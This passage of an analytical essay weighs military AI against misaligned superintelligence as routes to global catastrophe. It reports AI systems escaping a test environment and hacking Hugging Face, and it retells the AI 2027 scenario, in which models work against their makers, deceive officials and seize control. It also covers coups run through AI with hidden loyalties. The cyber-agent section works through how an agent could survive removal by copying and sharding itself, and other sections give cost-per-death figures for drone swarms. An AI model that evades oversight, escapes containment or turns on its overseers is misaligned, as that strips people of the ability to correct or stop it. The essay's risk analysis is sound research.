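Some supporters of the military argument hold the second belief. In a *Guardian* op-ed summarised in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender treat superintelligence as hypothetical and argue that interest in it leads policymakers to overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Lennard makes a similar complaint about talk of existential risk.

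If superintelligence will never be built, military use is the likelier route, however small its own probability. But this argument depends on the case against superintelligence, and the failures of military AI add very little to that case. When a language model invents a nuclear shipment, armies have good reason not to trust today's language models, but we can infer little from that failure about what a system built five years later could do.

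Other authors don't rule out superintelligence as a danger but focus on military AI. Maas and colleagues set human-level AI aside as outside their subject, while warning that it could be especially dangerous in military hands. Dubber and Lazar expect cyberwar software to come first. Because these authors don't rule out superintelligence, they have to argue that the military danger is larger or that it is more urgent, which is a different claim and easier to defend. Biddle calls the stories of AI extinction vague, which is compatible with either position.

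Some writers don't choose between the two routes. Klare, who writes a great deal about war, believes a superintelligent system would owe "zero loyalty" to its creators. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026), fears a future in which terrorists and major militaries fight each other with unreliable AI. Torres also thinks superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction even if its makers built what they call a safe one.

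### The threat multiplier

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, makes a more careful version of the military argument. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier". On this view, military AI is dangerous mainly because it raises other risks, including great-power war, nuclear war and a loss of control over advanced AI, and less because of the people the weapons kill directly.

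Military AI multiplies risk in several ways. It shortens the time leaders have to decide, and automation bias leads people to accept bad advice from machines. Complicated systems have unforeseen accidents, which an opponent may mistake for attacks. Military competition may also make states less careful with more advanced AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add a political effect. They argue that a government may be more willing to start a war if it can send machines instead of soldiers, because it will have fewer deaths to justify to the public.

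A small increase in the risk of nuclear war could matter more than a terrible new weapon, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war in the next thirty years, that it would kill two billion people, and that military AI raises the chance to 11%. The extra percentage point adds 20 million expected deaths. A drone attack that was certain to happen and killed a million people would add a twentieth as many. If robots saved 20,000 lives a year by replacing soldiers, they would save 600,000 over the same period, which is 3% of the 20 million.

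By the same arithmetic, there would be a case in favour of military AI if better information lowered the chance of war from 10% to 9%. This version of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI raises or lowers that chance. It also doesn't show that superintelligence is the less likely route, since Founders Pledge includes the danger from advanced AI among the risks that are multiplied.

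### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Military AI might also kill on a huge scale without nuclear weapons. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which small drones recognise their victims, fly to their heads and explode. People already worried about AI disagreed about the film, and some thought it a distraction from the risk of self-improving systems. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian had already urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and effort, not to campaign for a ban.

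A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot. Autonomous drones remove that requirement, because a handful of people could launch as many as they could afford. Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thinks each drone might cost as little as $100. If half fail, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling this to cover delivery gives $400 per death, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

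Swarms would save a nuclear power little or no money compared with nuclear bombs. Maas and colleagues put the price of a US B61 nuclear bomb at about $4.9 million. If one bomb killed 100,000 people, that would be $49 per death, not counting the aircraft. Swarms would be more attractive to a state without nuclear weapons, because it could build them without uranium or plutonium. They would also leave a city standing. A government could direct them at one ethnic group, and leaders who would never use a nuclear bomb might be willing to use swarms in this way. Maas and colleagues single out genocide and mass repression as cases that need more research.

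If Aguirre's figures are scaled up, killing a million people, Maas and colleagues' threshold, would take two million drones and $400 million. Killing 10% of humanity would take more than 1.6 billion drones and about $330 billion. Large states could easily afford $400 million, so money isn't the obstacle at the lower threshold.

Maas and colleagues doubted that anybody could make and deliver enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so two million killer drones would have used up 40% of a year's civilian production. Russia and Ukraine have since begun building millions of small drones a year, and production no longer looks like much of a barrier at the lower threshold. But their war also suggests that a 50% success rate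 is too generous, at least against people who can hide, jam signals and shoot back. Both sides have used enormous numbers of drones, most of them with human pilots, and have killed far fewer than one person for every two drones.

Delivery is a harder problem. The smallest drones can't carry much of a weapon or fly far, and longer range makes them bigger and more expensive. An attacker could put more explosive on each one, but Maas and colleagues point out that the explosive then becomes the limiting factor. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack of this size unnoticed. Most states that could manage it already have deadlier weapons. One expert whom Maas and colleagues quote thinks a swarm could match the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most larger nuclear weapons.

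In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, written around 2018, Turchin asked what it would take to kill everybody with drones. He began with ten billion drones at $30 each, the online price of a small camera drone, or $300 billion in total. Their batteries would last about ten minutes. He guessed that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10, and he thought mass production might bring it to about $1.30. Weight is a bigger obstacle, because ten billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh a million tonnes, and somebody would have to spread them over every inhabited part of the world.

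Turchin concluded that drones alone could cause human extinction only if they became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, armies planned to use swarms against civilians, and human-level AI arrived late. He put the chance of this at about 1% but gave no time period, so the figure means little more than "unlikely". The last condition matters for comparing the two routes because faster AI research leaves less time to build billions of drones before something more powerful exists.

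Turchin is more persuasive about what happens once a state has a large robot army for ordinary military reasons. Turning that army on humanity would then take very little intelligence. He writes the program in a few lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. A hacker might be able to do this, and an escaped AI wouldn't have to invent its own weapons.

Smaller swarms could also do great harm, because the victims may not know who sent them. Turchin worries that somebody could start a world war by staging an attack that looks like another country's work. But doubt about the culprit might also make a government wait before it retaliates, so anonymity doesn't always make war more likely. Larger swarms are harder to keep anonymous, because few factories could supply two million armed drones and intelligence services would know where to look. An anonymous swarm would probably have to provoke a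 war to cause a global catastrophe, because it would be too small to cause one directly.

### Cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar think it is a mistake to focus on physical weapons, because a rogue tank that runs out of fuel is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. They worry more about *military AI cyber agents*, which are AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without a human operator.

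They describe how one might work. A government tells the system to disrupt another country's election. A planning module sends a second module to find the electoral commission's website and network addresses. Other modules look for weaknesses, write malicious software and send convincing emails to the staff. Once inside, the system reads the commission's documents and finds that it prints the voter rolls a week before polling day. So it wipes the servers and their backups eight days before polling day, when there is too little time to recover.

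When Dubber and Lazar wrote this in 2025, AI tools could handle nearly all the stages separately, but the planner that ties them together was weak. According to Klare, OpenAI's models have since got out of a closed test environment, created many agents and hacked into Hugging Face, a library of AI models. This suggests that the planner is no longer so weak. But surviving for months on the open internet while governments try to remove the system would be harder than breaking into one company.

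Dubber and Lazar theorize that an agent could survive by copying itself to many machines, so that seizing one would not stop it. It could also split itself into parts that run on different computers (*sharding*), so that no one machine holds the whole system, and keep each part in several places. If defenders cleaned one machine, the rest of the network could replace what was lost.

An agent's chance of surviving removal by copying itself across many machines depends on how many copies it makes and whether each machine can hold a complete one. Suppose an agent occupies 100 machines and defenders have a 90% chance of cleaning each one, independently of the others. If every machine holds a complete copy, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Suppose instead that the agent is too large for one machine, so it splits into 20 parts with five copies of each.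 The chance that at least one copy of a given part survives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The agent needs all 20 parts, so its chance of surviving is 0.41²⁰, less than one in 50 million. With 50 copies of each part, on 1,000 machines, the chance rises to about 90%.

So splitting an agent across computers makes it easier to hide but also much easier to destroy, unless it has infected a great many of them. A complete copy is harder to destroy but needs powerful hardware, which is scarcer and easier to monitor. Dubber and Lazar admit that an agent spread across the internet would also run slowly, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They answer the objection that defenders would notice so much data moving by listing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that large organisations, including AT&T, failed to spot in time.

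Dubber and Lazar give two reasons a government might build something so hard to stop. First, the ability to cut off a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful threat. Second, a state could leave an agent in place to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government, as a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent. Both uses require a weapon that attacks what people need to live and that outsiders can't switch off.

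The path from broken infrastructure to mass death is the least developed part of their argument, since they offer no estimate of the death toll. Without electricity, water pumps and sewage works stop, and hospitals fall back on diesel generators. Filling stations can't pump fuel, so the lorries that carry food, medicine and more diesel stop too. People who depend on medical machines or refrigerated drugs die first. Dirty water then spreads disease, and hunger follows if the failure lasts for months. Most of the deaths come late, so the toll depends on how fast engineers can restore service. They can restore wiped computers in days or weeks, but replacing destroyed generators and transformers takes far longer, especially if many countries need new ones at once.

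Suppose an outage eventually kills 1% of the people it affects. To kill a million, it would have to affect 100 million people, which is conceivable if it hits a large country or several smaller ones. Even if it affected everyone on Earth, it would kill about 80 million, a tenth of what the 10% threshold requires. To meet that threshold, the outage would have to be worldwide and last long enough to kill one person in ten. Dubber and Lazar never claim that an outage would kill that many. They define a catastrophe as starting at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed some 230,000 people.

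Past attacks are also a reason to be cautious about estimating the death toll. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 but caused nothing close to mass death. An adaptive weapon aimed at power and water systems would be worse, though operators can limit the harm by separating their networks and keeping manual controls.

A cyber agent could kill far more people by starting a war. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* draws this lesson from the Hugging Face case, in which the victim didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI admitted responsibility. One AI researcher said that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the attack an act of cyberwarfare. In a crisis, a government might have to guess who was responsible while its power stations were failing.

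### Would armed forces let this happen?

Armies have good reason to want weapons that obey, since soldiers' lives depend on their equipment working as it should, and a drone that might attack its own side is useless to a general. This makes some of the wilder scenarios look much less likely.

An obedient system can still be wrong. The language model behind the false ship report did what the analyst asked. Perfect obedience also removes a safeguard, because a system that never refuses will carry out mistaken orders. The request for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" suggests a move toward such systems. Two obedient systems can also produce a result that neither side wanted. Each army wants its weapons to be predictable to itself and unpredictable to the enemy, and both want them to react faster than a person can. The military analyst Paul Scharre asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez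 how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speed, and said that there was no good answer. Obedience is harder to guarantee in cyber agents, because if an agent is designed so that the enemy can't shut it down, its owner may not be able to either.

A second reason for optimism is that armies introduce weapons gradually and can learn from accidents, whereas the first serious failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to learn from it. Learning from accidents works well for failures that happen often, such as drones hitting the wrong vehicle.

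Learning from experience works badly for rare failures. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. An early-warning system that had performed perfectly in 300 serious crises could still have a 1% chance of failing in the next. No country has had anything like 300 such crises, and exercises are a poor substitute because nobody in them believes the missiles are real. Secrecy slows learning further, because others can't learn from near misses that an army hides.

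The last objection is that even a terrible war has limits. Drones have to reach their victims, and engineers eventually repair power grids. These limits matter little at the lower thresholds, but they are a serious problem for the claim that military AI is the likelier route to extinction. Turchin answers that a world war could combine weapons with different limits. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease would spread to remote places, and drones would hunt people who had escaped both. That might happen, but several weapons would have to work at once on a scale that nobody has attempted, so one could no longer argue that the military route needs fewer assumptions.

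## The view that the two routes are connected

Many writers refuse to choose between the two routes. They accept that a misaligned superintelligence could end civilisation and that armies are adopting unreliable AI, but they think that each danger increases the other and that separate probabilities are therefore misleading.

The claim that the two routes are connected can mean four different things, and a person can believe any of them without believing the others. Some people mean that military rivalry makes a misaligned system more likely, because governments in a race skimp on safety. Some mean that armies will give such a system the weapons it would otherwise have to seize. Others expect a self-improving system to come first and then seek military power. And some think a catastrophe could come from many systems and institutions at once, with none of them in charge.

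### Why rivals cut corners

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10% risk, even though it endangers everyone on Earth.

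The table below uses those two percentages in a game between two states, A and B. The scores are invented. Peace and winning a war both score 0, losing a war scores −100 and extinction scores −300. Each state that rushes adds a separate 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, a state that holds back while its rival rushes loses the war 99% of the time.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
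| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −119, B: −30 |
| **A rushes** | A: −30, B: −119 | A: −57, B: −57 |

The −119 is the sum of −30 for a 10% chance of extinction and −89 for an 89% chance of defeat. When both states rush, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither gains an advantage.

A loses less by rushing if B rushes, and does better by holding back if B holds back. Both states could keep rushing or both could keep holding back, and which pattern they settle into depends on trust. With these scores, A should hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that B will. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same trap in a short story about officials who would like every country to automate less but don't believe their adversaries will.

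Trust is no longer enough if leaders also want to win. Once the value of victory exceeds the value of peace by more than about 34 points, A should rush no matter what B does, so a promise from B makes no difference. The states would then need a way to inspect each other and punish cheating.

The result also depends on how bad leaders think extinction would be. If a rival rushes, rushing too removes an 89% chance of defeat but adds nine percentage points to the chance of extinction. That is worthwhile only if leaders think extinction is less than about ten times as bad as losing. Most defeated countries keep most of their people, so a government that believed the 10% risk of extinction and cared about its citizens would often hold back. Governments that rush probably don't believe that figure, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is in effect putting it at zero.

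Leaders have knowingly taken enormous shared risks before. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But that crisis ended in a bargain, which shows that frightened rivals can sometimes cooperate.

Only part of the pressure to rush is military. Companies also race for customers and investors, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat this corporate race as a danger in its own right. In 2023, leading labs ignored the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause even though they were not in a military conflict. Ending military rivalry would weaken the incentive to cut corners, but companies would still race for customers and investors.

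### Handing over the weapons

Richards and colleagues were reassured that governments decide whether an AI system controls weapons of mass destruction. Some of those who connect the two routes fear that governments will give AI systems this control for ordinary military reasons, before anyone knows whether the systems are trustworthy. As war gets faster, a commander who waits for human judgment may lose to one who doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. The agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and a later version might have struck back without human approval.

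Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, work through a whole takeover month by month. Their scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and in the "race" ending nearly everyone dies. These are its main steps:

| When | What happens | Does it depend on a military decision? |
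|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research | Yes, a minor one |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage | Yes |
| August 2027 | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese approaches about arms control lead nowhere | Yes |
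| October 2027 | After evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it | No, but fear of falling behind China drives the vote |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends, and the president rejects a Chinese offer to pause | No, but the race drives the refusal, since OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning |
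| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and commanders | Partly |
| 2028 | Agent-5 convinces US commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they take humans out of the loop while DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing | Yes |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace and replace themselves with a joint successor | Partly, since both armies stop their build-up |
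| 2030 | The successor releases a dozen biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones | No |

*AI 2027* makes a much better case that rivalry is dangerous than that military deployment is. In its scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, and commanders don't take humans out of the loop until 2028. Agent-5 has already won by the time it gets the weapons. The catastrophe results from the committee's October vote, made out of fear of losing to China, and the refusal to pause, which came from confidence about beating it. In the happier ending, which branches off at the October vote, humans stay in control.

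Deployment still helps Agent-5. In December 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gather power quietly. It then uses the arms build-up as an excuse to fill special economic zones with factories, which by the end of 2028 produce a million robots a month. It might have found another excuse, though. Investors are putting trillions of dollars into the zones, and most of the new capacity goes into building more factories rather than weapons. The system that finally kills people uses germs, not weapons the military gave it.

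A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere, and its authors present it as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their median estimates were later. The scenario is useful for seeing how the parts could fit together, but much less useful for judging how likely the whole is. In one respect, it was too slow. The Pentagon announced its awards to four leading AI companies in July 2025, more than a year before the equivalent step in the scenario.

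The handover of weapons matters more if the AI is less capable than Agent-5. A mediocre system couldn't design a plague or win over a cabinet. But if it already ran a robot army, it could cause a catastrophe with only the few lines of code that Turchin described.

### An AI that arms itself

The causation can also run the other way. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, extends this argument to military power. They argue that a system whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with its owners, governments, other teams building AI and any AI those teams produce, and so has reason to acquire the means of beating them. They define these means as anything that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation, which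 includes computer viruses as well as tanks.

Turchin and Denkenberger think this holds even for a benevolent AI. An AI with the goal of protecting everyone has to be able to stop less benevolent rivals, and may treat some deaths as justified. They compare this with communism, which promised workers a better life but ended up devoting a huge share of Soviet resources to arms. An AI might also never disarm, because there is always another possible enemy, including aliens.

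How violent this gets depends on the size of the system's lead. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone could disarm its rivals so subtly that few people would call it a war. A system only slightly ahead, and short of time, would have to use cruder methods that take less planning, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple bioweapon. It might cause a global catastrophe to stop rival AIs from appearing, if it had its own power supply and a safe place to run.

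Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate how small a lead could be. If 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment within one year, the gap between the first and the second would be about eight hours. They acknowledge that most real teams are working on narrow AI, and with ten teams the average gap would be more than a month. Still, their argument implies that the two routes are most tightly connected when the leading system is not overwhelmingly superior. An AI that left everyone else far behind, as in the classic story, would depend least on armies.

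They also argue that the winning system will probably come from a military project. An AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, which is difficult because escaping favours a small, agile program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement takes a bigger program and a long time working on itself. A system whose owners help it at every stage avoids this conflict. Owners who want to use AI to dominate the world are likely to be soldiers, or at least to think like them, and the system can turn on them after helping them win.

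The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Human help is clearly an advantage, but companies provide it too. OpenBrain's staff help Agent-4 improve itself because they want to beat their competitors, so the system doesn't need to escape. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that the AI race is mainly between companies and universities, although they expect governments to take over civilian research if its military value becomes obvious, as happened with the atomic bomb. Their argument therefore implies that a project in which humans help the AI is the most likely to win, whether or not it belongs to an army.

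The prospect of superintelligence could cause a war even if nobody ever built it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a state falling behind may expect to lose everything once its rival succeeds, which gives it a reason to attack the rival's data centres, chip factories or scientists while it still can, perhaps with nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon draws up a plan for such an attack, although the United States is ahead. A war could start this way because a government believed the forecasts, without any misaligned system or faulty military AI.

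### Catastrophes that nobody starts

Several writers think a catastrophe could happen without the villain that takeover stories usually have. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that gradually automate their management and trade mostly with each other. No company intends harm, and each would lose business if it stopped. But together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and by the time people understand this, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The story includes almost nothing military apart from those defences.

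*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people. Today's economy meets people's wants largely because it depends on them as workers and consumers. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, people lose that income, and businesses have less reason to produce what they want. Likewise, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to respond to its citizens.

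This can happen without any system seeking power. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that doesn't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, they would no longer be able to afford land, energy or food, even though the economy's measured output was high. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and that giving each AI system the goals its designers intended wouldn't prevent it. Competition between firms would be enough to drive the process, though competition between armies could speed it up.

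Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives war a larger role, but only late in the process. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which one superintelligent system causes, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and lost rights have left the world fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She analyses the armed forces as one of three parts of society, along with the economy and politics, but military AI is not among the five harms that build up before the cyberattack.

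Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic fairly quickly.

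Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. In their accounts every feedback loop makes things worse, whereas people who dislike a technology's effects on them often organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The complaint is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries during the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. But Jedlička is right that neither scenario leaves much room for a major political backlash.

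Resistance may not make the world safer, though. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they *expect* superintelligence. It could be a strong protest movement that wins an international treaty, or a strike on a rival's data centres. If he is right, slow disempowerment is less likely than those who warn of it think, but war may be more likely.

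### Armies that never refuse

The most military of these scenarios is a coup, which requires neither a rogue AI nor a mistake. Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a very small group seize a country. People attempting a coup have always needed helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Robot soldiers and automated officials might obey such orders.

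Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military systems that obey one person instead of the law. Somebody at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues reason the same way, noting that even the worst governments of the past depended on people, which limited what they could do and eventually brought some of them down.

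A coup like this wouldn't count as an AI takeover, since humans would end up in charge, and it might kill relatively few people. But if the new rulers never had to fear their own soldiers, they might be impossible to remove, and a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe.

Making AI systems do exactly what their owners want is the standard answer to misalignment, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs for a coup. One commenter on the post joked that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it. The same commenter thought a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the whole operation, and they couldn't easily use people to monitor it.

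### Does the question still have an answer?

Even if the routes are this entangled, we can still ask which is likelier, because the catastrophe could end in different ways. A nuclear war that follows a false alarm and a takeover like the one in *AI 2027* are different events, even if the same arms race leads to both. The war would leave human governments, or what remains of them, in charge, while the takeover would leave the AI system in control.

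A few possible catastrophes fit neither route. A war over data centres would end like the military route, but nobody would have fought it without the prospect of superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment would leave humans powerless without a single system taking over. Someone who thinks cases like these are likely has good reason to reject the choice between the two routes, but someone who thinks they are rare does not.

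People who stress the connections between the two routes often assume that blocking any one step would prevent the catastrophe, so keeping AI out of weapons would protect us from a takeover as well as from war. Those who fear superintelligence most reply that a capable system would find another way to take over, but whether it could depends on how capable it is.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a system can get weapons in three ways: commanders hand them over, it hacks into them, or it builds its own. For a system only slightly better than people at hacking and building weapons, the chances might be 80%, 30% and 30%. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 90%. A perfectly enforced ban on the handover cuts that to 51%. If a much more capable system has the same 80% chance of a handover but a 95% chance of succeeding at each of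 the other two, the ban lowers its overall chance only from 99.95% to 99.75%.

A successful ban on superintelligence would also remove only some of the dangers. It would rule out the takeover in *AI 2027* and remove the main motive for bombing data centres. But it would not prevent a false warning from a system already in service, and obedient robot soldiers might not need to be superintelligent to put down a protest.

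A ban on AI-controlled weapons might delay a takeover even if it can't prevent one. Agent-5 didn't attempt an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. Keeping weapons under human control could extend the period in which people can switch such a system off, but the extra time is only useful if somebody notices what the system is doing.

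## Would AI turn a crisis into a nuclear war?

The higher death tolls on the military route depend on nuclear weapons, so the case for that route rests heavily on whether AI makes their use more likely. AI can affect any step in the chain of people and equipment that leads to a launch order, not only the final decision, which is the step people usually imagine a machine taking over.

### From a warning to an order

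The chain has four steps. First, satellites and radars detect something that might be a missile. Second, operators and analysts assess whether the signal is real and how it fits with what else they know about the enemy. Third, officials advise the leader on what seems to be happening and set out the options. Fourth, the leader gives an order, which travels over communication links to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. In the United States, only the president can give that order. P. W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, says in AI Frontiers that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response.

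A government that expects an attack to destroy its missiles on the ground has to decide whether to launch them before the warheads arrive. Some governments have more time. Britain, as Maas and colleagues note, keeps all its nuclear weapons at sea. If its submarines would survive an attack, a prime minister can wait to find out whether a warning was real and still retaliate the next day.

A nuclear war could also grow out of a conventional one, with no missile warning at the start. Leaders might then have days to decide, and might first use a small nuclear weapon against troops. Detection matters less in such a war, and intelligence and advice matter more.

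### Six ways AI could raise the risk

The table lists the six ways that Maas and colleagues describe and adds whether a firm rule that only humans may order a launch would prevent each one.

| Where AI comes in | Step it affects | How it could lead to war | Would the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authorises a launch, or chooses targets after the order | Order | A false alarm leads straight to an attack | Yes, for launches |
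| AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders think it does | Advice and order | Leaders rush and act on poor information | No |
| AI runs systems around the nuclear forces, such as power grids, intelligence computers and the vehicles that carry warheads | Any | A fault spreads into the nuclear system | No |
| AI produces convincing false information | Assessment and advice | Leaders believe in a threat that doesn't exist | No |
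| AI helps hackers break into nuclear command and control | Detection and order | Warning systems fail, or the victim takes the intrusion for the start of a strike | No |
| AI helps to find an enemy's hidden weapons | All, by adding time pressure | A government that fears losing its weapons fires first | No |

Only the first way hands the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came close to doing this late in the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Officers could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with only a few people involved.

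The second way is that a government may hurry its own decisions because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its enemy's AI can plan a strike in minutes.

The sixth is the hardest to solve with better engineering. Cheap underwater drones might track the submarines that let a government wait before retaliating. The World Economic Forum (2018) imagined a system that combined drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary's weapons, and warned that the adversary might then fear a disarming first strike. The AI in this scenario makes no mistakes, and the adversary grows more afraid as the system improves.

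*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) separates the risks of a country's own AI from the risks of an adversary's. A government can test, restrict or switch off its own AI. It can't do that to an adversary's AI, which might corrupt the government's warning network, feed its leaders disinformation or expose its submarines. The risks in the last three rows of the table come mostly from an adversary's AI.

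A third party could also provoke a nuclear war, as in the faked attack that worried Turchin. Nuclear strategists call a war *catalytic* if an outsider deliberately sets two nuclear powers against each other. The outsider is usually assumed to be a smaller nuclear state, an ally who wants help, or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026), prompted by the summer's break-ins, extends the idea to an AI system acting for itself. This extension is speculative, as Panda acknowledges.

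### Could AI catch false alarms?

AI could also lower the risk, most obviously by recognising false alarms. But how much a leader should trust such a system depends on a calculation that is easy to get wrong.

Suppose that one alarm in 10,000 is a real attack, and that an AI system flags 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of false alarms. Out of 10,000 alarms, it will almost certainly flag the real one, along with about 100 false ones. So when the system reports an attack, there is only about a 1% chance that the attack is real, though a president who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily think the chance is 99%.

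If a second system of the same quality also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50%, and a third report raises it to 99%. These figures hold only if the systems make different mistakes. If the armed forces use one AI model to merge the satellite, radar and intelligence data, or train three models on the same examples, three reports may be little better evidence than one. Good training examples are also scarce, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

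Still, AI could help a careful government by searching for innocent explanations of an alarm and reminding officials how rare real attacks are. Cutting the time needed for analysis from eight minutes to two could give the president six more minutes to think. But leaders might not get those minutes, because the military might use faster analysis to demand a faster decision.

### What AI did in simulated crises

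Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have language models act them out. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Payne built on two studies from 2024, when the models were much weaker. By his account, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their behavior depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

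In Payne's tournament, each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

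Payne also added accidents. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, which included threats, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something more extreme. Only the state that had the accident knew it was accidental. At 10% per action, a state that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. In the tournament, 86% of games had at least one.

This is how far the models went:

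| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, gestures or threats | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of battlefield (tactical) nuclear weapons | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | Three instances | Never | Once | Twice |

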